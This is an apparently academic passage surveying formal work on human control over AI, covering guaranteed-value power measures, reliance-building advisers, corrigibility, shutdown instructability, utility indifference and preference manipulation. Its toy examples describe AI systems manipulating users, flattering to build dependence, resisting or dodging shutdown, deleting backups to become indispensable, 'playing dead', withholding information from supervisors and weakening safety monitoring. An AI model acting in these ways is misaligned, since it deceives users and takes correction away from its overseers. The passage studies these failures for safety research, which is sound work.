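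She can still do better by tossing a coin. If the machine can't predict the toss, she gets room 1 half the time under either wiring. The logics of ability described above would show only that she cannot force room 1, but a measure that uses probabilities can include her 50% chance of getting it.

### Comparing whole sets of futures

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds such a measure. It first compares situations without assigning them numbers. In a Markov decision process with discount factor γ, each policy produces a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. With γ = 0.9, a woman who spends one step in the corridor and then stays in room 3 forever has a record of 0.1 for the corridor and 0.9 for room 3. The feasible set of a situation contains the records of all the policies she could follow.

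One situation gives at least as much power as another if its feasible set contains the other's. Equivalently, its best attainable value is at least as high for every utility function, which here means any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to states and actions. If the second situation allowed a future that the first did not, some utility function would assign that future a higher value than any future the first allows.

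The woman has more power if her panel works doors 1, 2 and 3 than if it works only doors 1 and 2. The order does not rank a panel that works doors 1 and 2 against one that works doors 3 and 4. Oberman's example of such a pair is a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. To rank these pairs, we need a way to turn each feasible set into a number, and Oberman regards POWER and empowerment as two ways of doing so. Two such measures can agree whenever one set contains the other and still disagree about other pairs. In the earlier switchboard example, neither the rooms nor the switches offered everything the other did, so empowerment and individual power could rank them differently.

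Taken literally, this order never ranks two different states of the same world. The record includes the present moment, so a utility function that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state a higher value than any other state, even one from which the agent could shut down a step later. The same argument applies to any pair of states. Leaving the present moment out of the record, much as Turner and colleagues do in POWER, would fix this problem. The problem doesn't affect Oberman's main results, which compare the same state under different amounts of AI influence.

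### Guaranteed value

When an AI also affects what happens, the futures a person can bring about depend on what the AI does. Oberman therefore defines her power by what she can guarantee. For a utility function u, her guaranteed value is

W_u = max over her policies of (min over the AI's policies of V_u),

where V_u is the expected discounted total of u. She picks the policy whose worst case is best. Her power is the whole family of these values, one for every utility function, so nobody has to decide which goals matter or how likely each one is. This avoids the averaging over reward functions that Thorstad and Tarsney criticised in the power-seeking theorems.

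Guaranteed value is a minimum over the AI's choices but an average over chance events. Suppose room 3 is worth 1 to the woman and everything else is worth 0. If the door jams at random 10% of the time, her guaranteed value for one attempt is 0.9. If the machine could seal the door at any time, her guaranteed value is 0, even if it would do so only 10% of the time. Oberman presents the minimum as a quantitative version of Pettit's non-domination, and it preserves Pettit's distinction between an obstacle and a master.

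As with the viability kernel, the results for the six door cases depend on what we assume the machines can do. If each machine physically cannot depart from its usual behaviour, the woman can guarantee any room with the obedient machine but only room 1 with the blocked one. If the machines are six programs running on the same hardware, and that hardware can seal the doors, she can guarantee no room in any of the six cases.

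Like reachability, the measure doesn't depend on whether she knows which policy is best, so a scrambled machine that cannot change its rule gets the highest score even if she doesn't know the rule. Treating each rule she considers possible as another choice the machine could make would correct this.

Oberman measures the AI's power by how far it could move the world from the course it would take if the person acted on her own. The distance is the total variation between the two courses, which is the largest difference in the share of discounted time they spend in any set of states and actions. An AI that can only cause damage therefore counts as powerful, which is reasonable for a measure of threat. But the measure doesn't distinguish sending her to the wrong room from sending her off a cliff if both happen equally often.

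### An adviser whose influence grows

Oberman applies these definitions to an AI that can only give advice. Many people would consider such a system safe, because anyone can ignore advice. The model has a number ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows what the adviser says. With probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway, and with probability ε she does what the message directs. Her reliance then changes according to

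ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t)),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η = 0.1 and δ = 0, her reliance rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, then to 0.271, and it approaches 1 if the adviser continues. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

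An adviser might build reliance because its reward is the user's approval. Suppose a flattering message gets 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer but raises ε, and people who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more. Flattery then reduces approval now but increases it later. In one version of the model, flattery increases the adviser's total discounted reward only if its discount factor is above 0.5, or above about 0.91 if each message builds reliance ten times more slowly. Two advisers with the same reward could therefore behave differently because one has short conversations and the other has a long relationship with the user.

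Giving the adviser more influence never increases what the person can guarantee, for any utility function. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done on her own. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes telling her to do what she was going to do anyway. This differs from the earlier example of the robot that unlocked new rooms without taking any of hers, because the adviser can affect the world only through her behaviour.

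There is also a limit on how much she can lose. Compared with what she could attain alone, her guaranteed value falls by at most

ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, out of a highest possible total of 10. At each step, the adviser has at most a 1% chance of diverting her. She can lose at most everything that remains, worth up to 10, from one diversion. The discounted number of steps at which it could happen is also 10. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.

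The actual loss depends on whether she can recover. If she loses only that step's reward each time she is diverted, the worst-case loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If one diversion traps her forever in a state worth nothing, the loss is about 0.83, which is close to the bound. The bound quickly becomes useless as influence grows. At ε = 0.05 it is 5 out of 10, and at ε = 0.1 it is 10, so it no longer rules out losing everything. For someone who cares more about the future, with γ = 0.99, it is already useless at ε = 0.01.

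These results assume a simplified person who, when she isn't following the advice, acts as if she had not read it, so she never uses a message to form a better plan of her own. Oberman shows that a person who did use messages this way could guarantee at least as much, so the bound may overstate her loss. But the guarantee at any moment treats ε as fixed, so it overstates what she can secure when the adviser is still gaining influence. The model also leaves out changes in what she wants. Oberman does not estimate ε for any real user, and calls the equation for reliance a caricature.

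### Where the loss comes from

Oberman divides a person's loss since the adviser arrived into two parts. The first reflects how far the world has already been steered, and is the gap between what she could have attained alone at the start and what she could attain alone from the present state. The second is the gap between what she could attain alone from the present state and what she can guarantee given the adviser's influence. If the adviser treats her better than the worst case, the difference reduces her total loss.

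Suppose she could once have attained 10 by herself. The world has since been steered so that she could attain only 7 alone, and because she relies on the adviser, she can guarantee only 4. The adviser is fairly helpful, so she can expect 6. Her loss is 3 from the change in the world, plus 3 because her guarantee is below what she could attain alone, minus 2 because she can expect more than her guarantee, for a total of 4.

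This credit makes the total a poor measure of domination. Suppose an adviser with an ε of 0.9 always tells her to do what she was going to do anyway. She gets everything she would have got alone, so her total loss is 0, but she can guarantee only a tenth of what she gets. She depends on the adviser as someone depends on Pettit's kindly master, and we have to look separately at what she can't guarantee to see that dependence.

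### Limits on influence and on session length

In Oberman's model, testing an adviser before release does not limit later losses. Even if the developer finds that people rarely follow the adviser blindly, their conversations with it change how often they do. Checking every message doesn't help either if the check only measures whether the message moves behaviour by more than the current ε. No message can do that, so every message passes while ε rises.

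By the bound above, a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation, limits the missing guarantee, but it does not limit how far the world can be steered. Suppose ε never exceeds 0.01, but the adviser keeps pushing towards a state from which there is no return. The chance that the person has avoided that state falls to about a half after 69 steps and continues towards zero. With γ = 0.9, her expected loss measured from the start is still only 0.83 out of 10, because discounting gives little weight to late disasters. Her expected loss can therefore be low even when she is almost certain to lose everything eventually.

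Regularly ending the relationship, for example by wiping the adviser's memory and letting the user's reliance return to zero, can limit influence by changing the adviser's incentives. If the session ends before flattery would produce a net gain in approval, an adviser that maximises approval has no reason to flatter. In Oberman's numerical example, the adviser's best strategy includes no flattery in sessions of 15 rounds but some in sessions of 16. The existence of a threshold matters more than its exact value. Resets do not limit influence within a session if the user already trusts the adviser at the start, or if the adviser has some other reason to seek influence.

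Neither safeguard reverses steering that has already happened or restores skills that people lose through lack of practice. A cap also blocks helpful as well as harmful influence, and a reset erases useful memory. The cap has to come from outside the conversation, and Oberman acknowledges that the people who enforce it may be using the same advisers.

### When the worst case is zero for everyone

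The main objection to guaranteed value is that it may not distinguish people with more control from people with less once AI is powerful enough to worry about. If an AI could kill anyone or destroy anything, the worst case would be about equally bad for everybody. Neither a prisoner in a cell nor a free citizen with a helpful AI could guarantee anything they care about.

Garrabrant's framework has the same problem. In an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. If we add a column to the table in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, every row contains a world without the agent. The agent can then no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, or that it exists and doesn't carry one, and it no longer controls anything.

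A defender of guaranteed value could accept this result. If an AI could do all this, people would have only what it let them keep, and a measure that showed otherwise would be misleading. Guaranteed value is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't help people choose between two policies that both score zero.

Giving people a protector may not raise the score either. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) makes a similar argument about the state. To be free from domination by their government, the people must have the power to resist it, but then they also have the power to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit reject this conclusion in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. An AI that guards people against other AIs raises the same difficulty. If it is strong enough to protect them, the worst case includes what the guardian itself might do.

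One possible repair is to restrict which AI behaviours count. Garrabrant's framework includes an operation called "assume", which removes columns from the table. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent controls its umbrella again. If we assume the revocable machine never seals the doors, the woman can guarantee any room. But a mistaken assumption would raise her score without making her safer.

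Her guarantee also depends on why we assume the machine can't seal the doors. It is real if the machine has no access to the locks. But if we rule out sealing because the machine has always behaved well, we are measuring control by permission again. A restriction therefore supports a guarantee only if the AI cannot lift it, which is hard to establish for a system that may find methods its designers did not think of. Heitzig and Potham's binding commitments likewise help only if the AI cannot break them.

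Pettit's own standard is less demanding than a worst-case guarantee. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if some still become victims of crime. A formal version could measure what a person can guarantee against an AI willing to accept a given amount of difficulty or risk. If sealing the doors required defeating three separate locks, the woman's guarantee would hold even if any two failed. She would score higher than someone protected by a single lock, although the worst case without a limit on difficulty or risk is the same for both. This assumes that the locks fail independently and that the AI can't make them easier to defeat, but a capable AI might find one flaw that opens all three.

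We could also replace the worst case with probabilities, as in the earlier calculations of empowerment and POWER for a machine with a 10% chance of sealing the doors. Such scores distinguish well between cases, but someone has to estimate the probabilities, and past behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI will do when it first has the opportunity to take over. The scores also conflict with Pettit's central claim, because a sufficiently reliable master would count as almost no threat to her control.

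We could report both what a person can expect and what she can guarantee. Suppose getting into a room is worth 1 to her. If a machine always obeys her but could refuse, she can expect 1 but guarantee 0. If she is locked in a cell, both numbers are 0, and if the machine obeys and cannot do otherwise, both are 1. The gap between the two numbers is the part of her expected success that depends on the AI choosing to obey. Estimating the first number still requires predicting what the AI will do, but an error in that prediction would not change the second.

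## Whether the AI follows instructions: corrigibility, instructability and non-obstruction

Even if engineers can't remove an AI's ability to refuse, they can try to build it so that it doesn't refuse. An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it and shut it down, and helps them do so. Corrigibility is one kind of control over an AI system.

### What a corrigible AI would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea because most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction. An AI is usually less likely to achieve its goal if it is shut down or if the goal is changed, so it has a reason to prevent both. It has a reason to keep its goal even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

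Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for corrigibility. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any AI it creates must be corrigible too.

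To make this precise, they studied a small model with a shutdown button. The AI acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. They looked for a utility function that would make the AI shut down when the button is pressed, give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and make it build only AIs that also obey shutdown commands. The AI should otherwise pursue its normal task. None of the functions they tried met all of these requirements.

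### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, kept these three steps and added the person's own utility. Their model is a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing can affect the next:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the AI's first decision, H is the human's request, D₂ is the AI's second decision, S is whether the AI shuts down, and U is how well things go for the human. H = 0 means the human asks the AI to stop. S = 0 means the AI and any other agents it has set to work have stopped. The diagram separates D₂ from S because an AI may decide to stop after it has created agents that carry on without it.

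Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users benefit from the conversation (l = 1) and half would be better off without it (l = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. Without manipulation, a user asks to continue if l = 1 and to stop if l = 0, while manipulation reverses the request. The chatbot then decides whether to continue (s = 1) or stop (s = 0), and the user's utility is

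u = s · (2l − 1),

which is 1 for a good conversation, −1 for a bad one and 0 if the chatbot stops.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions. Let U₀ be the utility the human would get if the AI shut down after its first decision.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI always shuts down if the human asks it to. The notation do(H = 0) means that we set the request to "stop" from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never make in practice.
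- **Vigilance:** if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0. Here i is the information the human has when deciding. Whenever shutdown would be better on average given that information, the human asks for it. Asking more often than necessary is allowed, so someone who always asks the AI to stop is perfectly vigilant.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

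An AI is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour always leaves the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI does not harm the human on average (E[U] ≥ 0).

The proof divides the situations the human might face into two groups. In the first, continuing looks worse than shutdown on the available information. A vigilant human then asks the AI to stop, an obedient AI stops, and the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown on average. Together, the two groups give E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution gives E[U₀] ≥ 0.

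The chatbot illustrates what can go wrong without obedience or vigilance. Every policy in this table is cautious, because stopping is always worth 0.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Leaves the user alone and never stops | No | Yes | 0 |
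| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of the request | No | Yes | 0.5 |

The chatbot that never stops averages 0 only because good and bad conversations are equally common. If three quarters of users were better off without it, the average would be −0.5. The manipulative but obedient chatbot does exactly what people ask after making them ask for the wrong thing.

Under the last policy, the chatbot reverses the request and then disobeys it. These two faults cancel out, so it continues exactly when the conversation is good. The user counts as vigilant because the chatbot already stops whenever stopping would be better, so the user never needs to ask. The three conditions are enough to prevent harm on average, but this policy shows that they are not necessary.

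Caution is meant to stop an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI that runs a clinic's records deletes the only backup. The clinic is now worse off by 5 if it keeps the AI, because the service is poor, but would be worse off by 10 if it shut the AI down. A vigilant manager has no reason to ask for shutdown, and the AI would obey if she did. Caution rules out this AI's behavior because E[U₀] is −10. But caution only constrains the average, so an AI could satisfy it even if shutdown would be disastrous in a few cases, as long as the outcomes under shutdown were good enough in others.

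Shutdown instructability covers much of what Soares and colleagues asked for, since the AI has to keep shutdown working and make sure its subagents stop too. It covers manipulation less well, because it leaves the AI free to influence a person's wishes about anything other than shutdown.

Shutdown instructability also differs from corrigibility because it depends only on what the AI does, whereas Soares and colleagues were partly concerned with what the AI attempts. An AI that tries to deceive its overseers and always fails could be shutdown instructable, but few people would call it corrigible. Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition because testing it doesn't require access to the AI's internal workings. Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on the human. The same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an expert who sees through its tricks but not with a child.

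### Stopping without being told

An AI could also stop when it should without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned if

E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i] implies P(S = 0 | i) = 1.

Shutdown alignment is defined like vigilance, except that the AI's shutdown replaces the human's request. Almost the same proof as before shows that a cautious, shutdown-aligned AI does not harm the human on average. Every shutdown-instructable AI is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. For example, the chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned, because it always stops when stopping is better.

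Under some conditions, however, a shutdown-aligned AI has to keep the human vigilant and obey every request to stop that the human actually makes. This holds if the AI is cautious, doesn't shut down every time, and can always bring about its own shutdown. Whenever the human asks it to stop, or fails to ask when they should, the AI must also be unable to rule out that stopping is better. Ignoring the request or letting the human's vigilance lapse would then risk missing a necessary shutdown, which a shutdown-aligned AI must never do. Carey and Everitt call this behavior weak shutdown instructability, because the AI might still disobey other requests if the human made them.

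The result depends on the AI staying uncertain about what people want. An AI that became sure could be shutdown aligned and still ignore them.

### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that the point of corrigibility is to stop an AI getting in our way, whatever we turn out to want. Turner called this non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, whichever of those goals we have, we would achieve it at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off.

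Carey and Everitt adapted this to the shutdown problem. They imagine changing the person's values, and any behaviour that would change as a result, while keeping the AI's policy the same. The AI is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after every change in a given set. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance.

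In one direction, the proof reuses the earlier argument. An obedient AI shuts down on request whatever the person values, and the changes preserve vigilance by assumption, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀] still holds. In the other direction, suppose the AI would disobey some request to stop. We can then imagine a person who makes that request and for whom being disobeyed is so bad that she would do better to shut the AI down. Similarly, if the AI sometimes leaves a person failing to ask for a shutdown she needs, we can imagine someone for whom continuing in those cases is extremely bad.

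An AI that merely guesses correctly fails this test. Suppose the users of the manipulative, disobedient chatbot come to care only about being obeyed. Continuing is worth 1 if they asked for it and −1 if they asked the chatbot to stop, while stopping is worth 0. The chatbot continues for the half who ask it to stop and stops for the half who ask it to continue. Their average utility is −0.5, so they would be better off shutting it down.

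The theorem doesn't cover a person who changes her mind and then pays less attention, because that change does not preserve vigilance. It also doesn't require caution, so the AI that deleted the clinic's backup can count as non-obstructive. Turner's original version handles that case better because it compares what happens with the AI on to what would have happened if it had never been switched on.

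### A stop button on the panel

We can apply these definitions to the doors by adding a stop button to the panel and counting a machine as shut down if it leaves every door closed. If we also assume staying in the corridor is worth 0 to the woman, every machine is cautious.

The guessing machine ignores the whole panel, including the new button. It leaves the doors closed whenever she would rather stay in the corridor, so it is shutdown aligned. If she presses the stop button only when she wants the doors closed, the machine also stops every time she presses it, so it is weakly shutdown instructable. But it isn't obedient, because pressing the button doesn't cause it to stop. If she pressed the button when the machine had guessed that she wanted room 3, room 3 would open anyway.

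This matters if she changes her mind in a way the machine doesn't detect. Carey and Everitt's model considers changes in a person's utility that alter nothing the AI can observe, so no guesser could detect them. Anyone who agrees with Pettit that the link between preference and outcome must be robust has some reason to accept this test. But someone who thinks a perfect guesser gives people control could fairly object that the model rules out such a guesser by assumption.

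The blocked machine is shutdown instructable if we give it a working stop button, even though the woman can only enter room 1, which the machine offers her, or stay in the corridor. The revocable machine also passes if it never seals the doors, because the definitions take its policy as given. People can therefore have complete control over whether an AI runs but very little control over the environment.

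### Training an AI to accept shutdown

**Utility indifference** is an attempt to give an AI no reason to care whether people shut it down. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator in case an AI misbehaves. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the detonator or the person. Indifference is meant to remove its reason to try.

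In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI gets its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a utility U_S that rewards shutting down, plus a compensation that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

If the AI expects 100 from its task and 0 from shutting down, the compensation is 100. A smaller amount would give it a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button, and a larger amount would give it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving badly.

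This compensation makes the AI shut down on request, but it has two bad side effects. One is that the AI won't give up even a little to make sure that other systems it builds can be shut down. For example, if it writes software for construction machinery and an emergency stop would take a minute to program, it leaves the stop out.

The AI also acts as if the button will never be pressed, which leads it to "manage the news". Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the AI builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The AI therefore values this plan at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

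Under Carey and Everitt's definitions, utility indifference achieves weak shutdown instructability if several assumptions hold. The main ones are that an indifferent AI leaves the human vigilant, and that it can still obey at the second decision no matter what it did at the first. The construction software violates the second of these assumptions.

**Causal indifference**, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, asks the AI to maximise

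E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is the reward for its task and R_S the reward for shutting down. The AI prepares for both instructions but gains nothing by making either more likely. It therefore has a reason to include the emergency stop. Carey and Everitt prove that it can be fully shutdown instructable, but they still have to assume that it leaves the human vigilant and is cautious.

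That assumption can fail because an AI with no incentive to change the request might still change it as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the operator increases the AI's reward for other reasons. Both kinds of indifferent AI therefore manipulate the operator, who sometimes fails to ask for a necessary shutdown, and the average utility is −1/4.

In an **assistance game**, the AI's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is, so it has a reason to learn from what the human does. Carey and Everitt show that such an AI is shutdown aligned if it has worked out the human's values, knows what the human has observed, and can control its own shutdown, and if the human never asks it to stop needlessly. It can still ignore instructions if its model of the human is wrong.

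In one example, an operator has one of three equally likely preferences and reports it to the AI. Manipulation shifts some operators' reports by one place and has no effect on others. An AI that expects manipulation to shift the report manipulates the operator and then corrects for the shift. If the manipulation has no effect on this operator, the correction turns an accurate report into a wrong one, and the average utility is −2/3. An AI that left the operator alone and followed the report would have achieved 2/3 with either kind of operator.

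More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a method on trained models. The method replaces the usual training signal with one based on how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI rejected all updates. In simple navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, the resulting systems accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no update came. These tests are evidence about obedience but don't settle whether a more capable system would keep its overseers vigilant.

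### Two attempts to formalise corrigibility itself

Max Harms has proposed a score for corrigibility that begins with a measure of power. It compares how good the outcome is, by a person's own values, when she acts on those values and when she acts as someone with randomly chosen values would. In both cases, anything else the AI could read about her, such as her expression, reflects the random values. The AI therefore gets credit only for responding to what she does. In symbols, her power is

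E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)],

where v is her values, d is the outcome if she acts on them and d′ is the outcome if she acts on the random ones.

Suppose the woman at the doors wants one room, worth 1, and the other three are worth 0. With the obedient machine, she gets 1 by acting on her own values and 1/4 on average by acting on random ones. Her power is the difference, 0.75. Her power is 0 with the blocked machine, because her action has no effect, and also with the guessing machine, which reads her wishes and ignores her actions. With the scrambled machine, if she trusts the labels, she gets 0 by acting on her own values and 1/4 on average by acting on random ones, so her power is −0.25.

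Harms then scores an AI's policy π by comparing it with π₀, a policy of doing nothing:

corrigibility(π) = [power under π − power under π₀] × similarity.

The similarity term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close people's likely values under π are to what they would have been under π₀. It is meant to discourage the AI from raising its score by changing what people want.

In a model with a single command, this AI would keep its options open and then shut down if told to. But Harms points out several failures. The AI would avoid conversations that help people rethink their values, and might refuse to protect them from manipulation by others. Over many steps, it might also refuse to shut down, because that would deprive people of a powerful assistant later. The multiplication also means that a policy that reduces people's power scores better if it changes their values too, because the negative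 number is multiplied by something smaller. An AI with the option of doing nothing would never need such a policy, but the score still ranks bad policies in the wrong order.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and gives the AI five ranked objectives. From most to least important, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. The AI maximises a weighted sum

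α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights fall quickly enough that success at the task can't make up for breaking a more important rule. One of the conditions is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task reward.

With B = 1, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this condition. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so the AI loses 20 points by not waiting. In return, it could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task, a total of 19. Since waiting also leaves the switch working, the AI waits.

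Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an optimal AI with suitable weights waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, makes only true statements and then does its task as well as it can. If the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. Nayebi extends the guarantee to games with many steps and to AIs that create copies of themselves.

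The result is useful, but much of it follows from the choice of objectives, because the AI waits for approval when waiting earns it the most reward. The proof that the human benefits still assumes, as in Carey and Everitt, that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. Truthfulness alone doesn't ensure vigilance, because an AI could say only true things and leave out the reason to stop it.

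Soares and colleagues had already objected to adding penalties for deception to an AI that has a reason to deceive. Such an AI would search for ways of misleading people that the penalties don't cover. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi's ranking prevents the task from outweighing the rules, but it doesn't stop the AI from looking for gaps in them. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning accurate objectives, and regards this as an ordinary machine learning problem. Whether it is ordinary depends on how accurate those objectives remain when a very capable system is optimising against them.

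### The human's true values

Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's actual utility. This is awkward because corrigibility was supposed to protect people when nobody had specified U correctly. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and it works by construction. But they point out that anyone who could give the AI U could tell it to maximise U instead.

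They reply that the definition provides a target for methods that don't need all of U. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, and researchers could detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Designers could make the AI more cautious by penalising large or irreversible side effects. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it gives up the guarantee, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1 and none of these methods has been proved to achieve that.

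### What counts as shutting down

We can define obedience without referring to the human's values, but we still have to define shutdown. Turning off a chatbot is easy, but cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity grid could be dangerous, and might achieve little if the AI has handed its work to other agents. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI halfway through constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling its machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the AI must keep running for days.

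Carey and Everitt suggest that the AI should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) offers a more formal answer, in which the designer chooses a set of safe states that the AI can't leave once it enters them. A safe state could be one in which the AI has stopped within five minutes of deployment without creating any remote subagents.

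This makes the definition exact, but someone still has to choose the right states, and small mistakes can matter. Gunter and colleagues prove a reassuring result for near-optimal AIs. Suppose every policy within ε of the best one reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best one does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like a safe one but that it can leave. Adding one such state can turn an AI that always shuts down into one that never does, however small the change to the environment.

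The meaning of an instruction can be just as unclear. In the shutdown problem, the request is either "stop" or "continue", which nobody can misread. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A definition of obedience to instructions in ordinary language would have to specify which actions an instruction authorises as well as which it requires.

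### The cost of supervision

A vigilant human has to keep judging whether the AI should continue, which takes a lot of effort if the AI works quickly or runs thousands of tasks at once. Shutdown alignment avoids this effort, but it loses the protection for people who change their minds.

Vigilance is less demanding than it sounds, because it depends on what the human knows. Suppose 90% of an AI's actions are worth 1 and 10% are worth −1, and a supervisor can't tell which is which. The average value is 0.8, so she can let all of them through and still count as vigilant. If she could check each action and stop the bad ones, the average would rise by only 0.1, to 0.9.

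If each bad action is worth −20 instead, the average value without checking is −1.1. A vigilant supervisor who can't check must stop everything and so gets 0, while one who can check still gets 0.9. Supervision is therefore worth most where rare failures are severe.

The same calculation shows that an AI can meet the definition of shutdown instructability while withholding useful information from its supervisor. In the milder case, an AI could hide which of its actions are bad, and the supervisor would remain vigilant because the average is still positive. She would lose the 0.1 per action that the information was worth. This contradicts Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information.

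## Who sets the goals: manipulation and changed preferences

Suppose the woman at the four doors arrives wanting room 3, but the persuading machine talks her into wanting room 1. She presses button 1, and room 1 opens. The machine decided where she would go, yet she still has the maximum score for reachability, empowerment and individual power because all four buttons work. If the machine has to obey every press, she can also guarantee whichever room she asks for.

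### The goal as an input

None of the measures of control over the environment described so far depends on which goal a person holds, so her score can't fall just because a machine has changed her goal.

A measure that uses her actual goal has the opposite fault. Suppose the blocked machine, which can open only room 1, serves visitors who are equally likely to want any of the four rooms. A quarter of them get what they want. If the machine talks everyone into wanting room 1, the success rate rises from 25% to 100%, although visitors have no more influence over which door opens.

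Such a measure gives a score M(s, g) for a state s and a goal g, and treats g as fixed. But if g depends on an earlier action m by the machine, the score is M(s, g(m)), and the machine can raise it by choosing m. Gradual shifts of this kind could also be profitable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that slowly moves users' preferences towards its own ends while seeming to serve their wishes.

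Chin and colleagues include goal-setting in their definition of control, but their formula also takes the goal as given. Adding the person's goal to the state doesn't settle which of her goals should count.

### Judging by earlier or later preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include preferences that an AI can change. Their model has a state of the world, s, and a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events. Each θ has its own reward function. The AI's action a can change both states, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′.

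In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his earlier views. The totals over three steps depend on which Bob does the judging:

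| Whose preferences count | AI does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Judging the AI by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but it would also lock in whatever views he started with. If he began as a conspiracy theorist, the AI's best policy would be to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

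One reply is that most learning changes beliefs and leaves preferences alone. If the woman learns that room 3 is flooded and asks for room 2, her original preference for a dry room can still explain her choice. This reply works when someone learns a fact, but not when someone comes to love opera by going to it.

Having an AI serve a person's original preferences doesn't even rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

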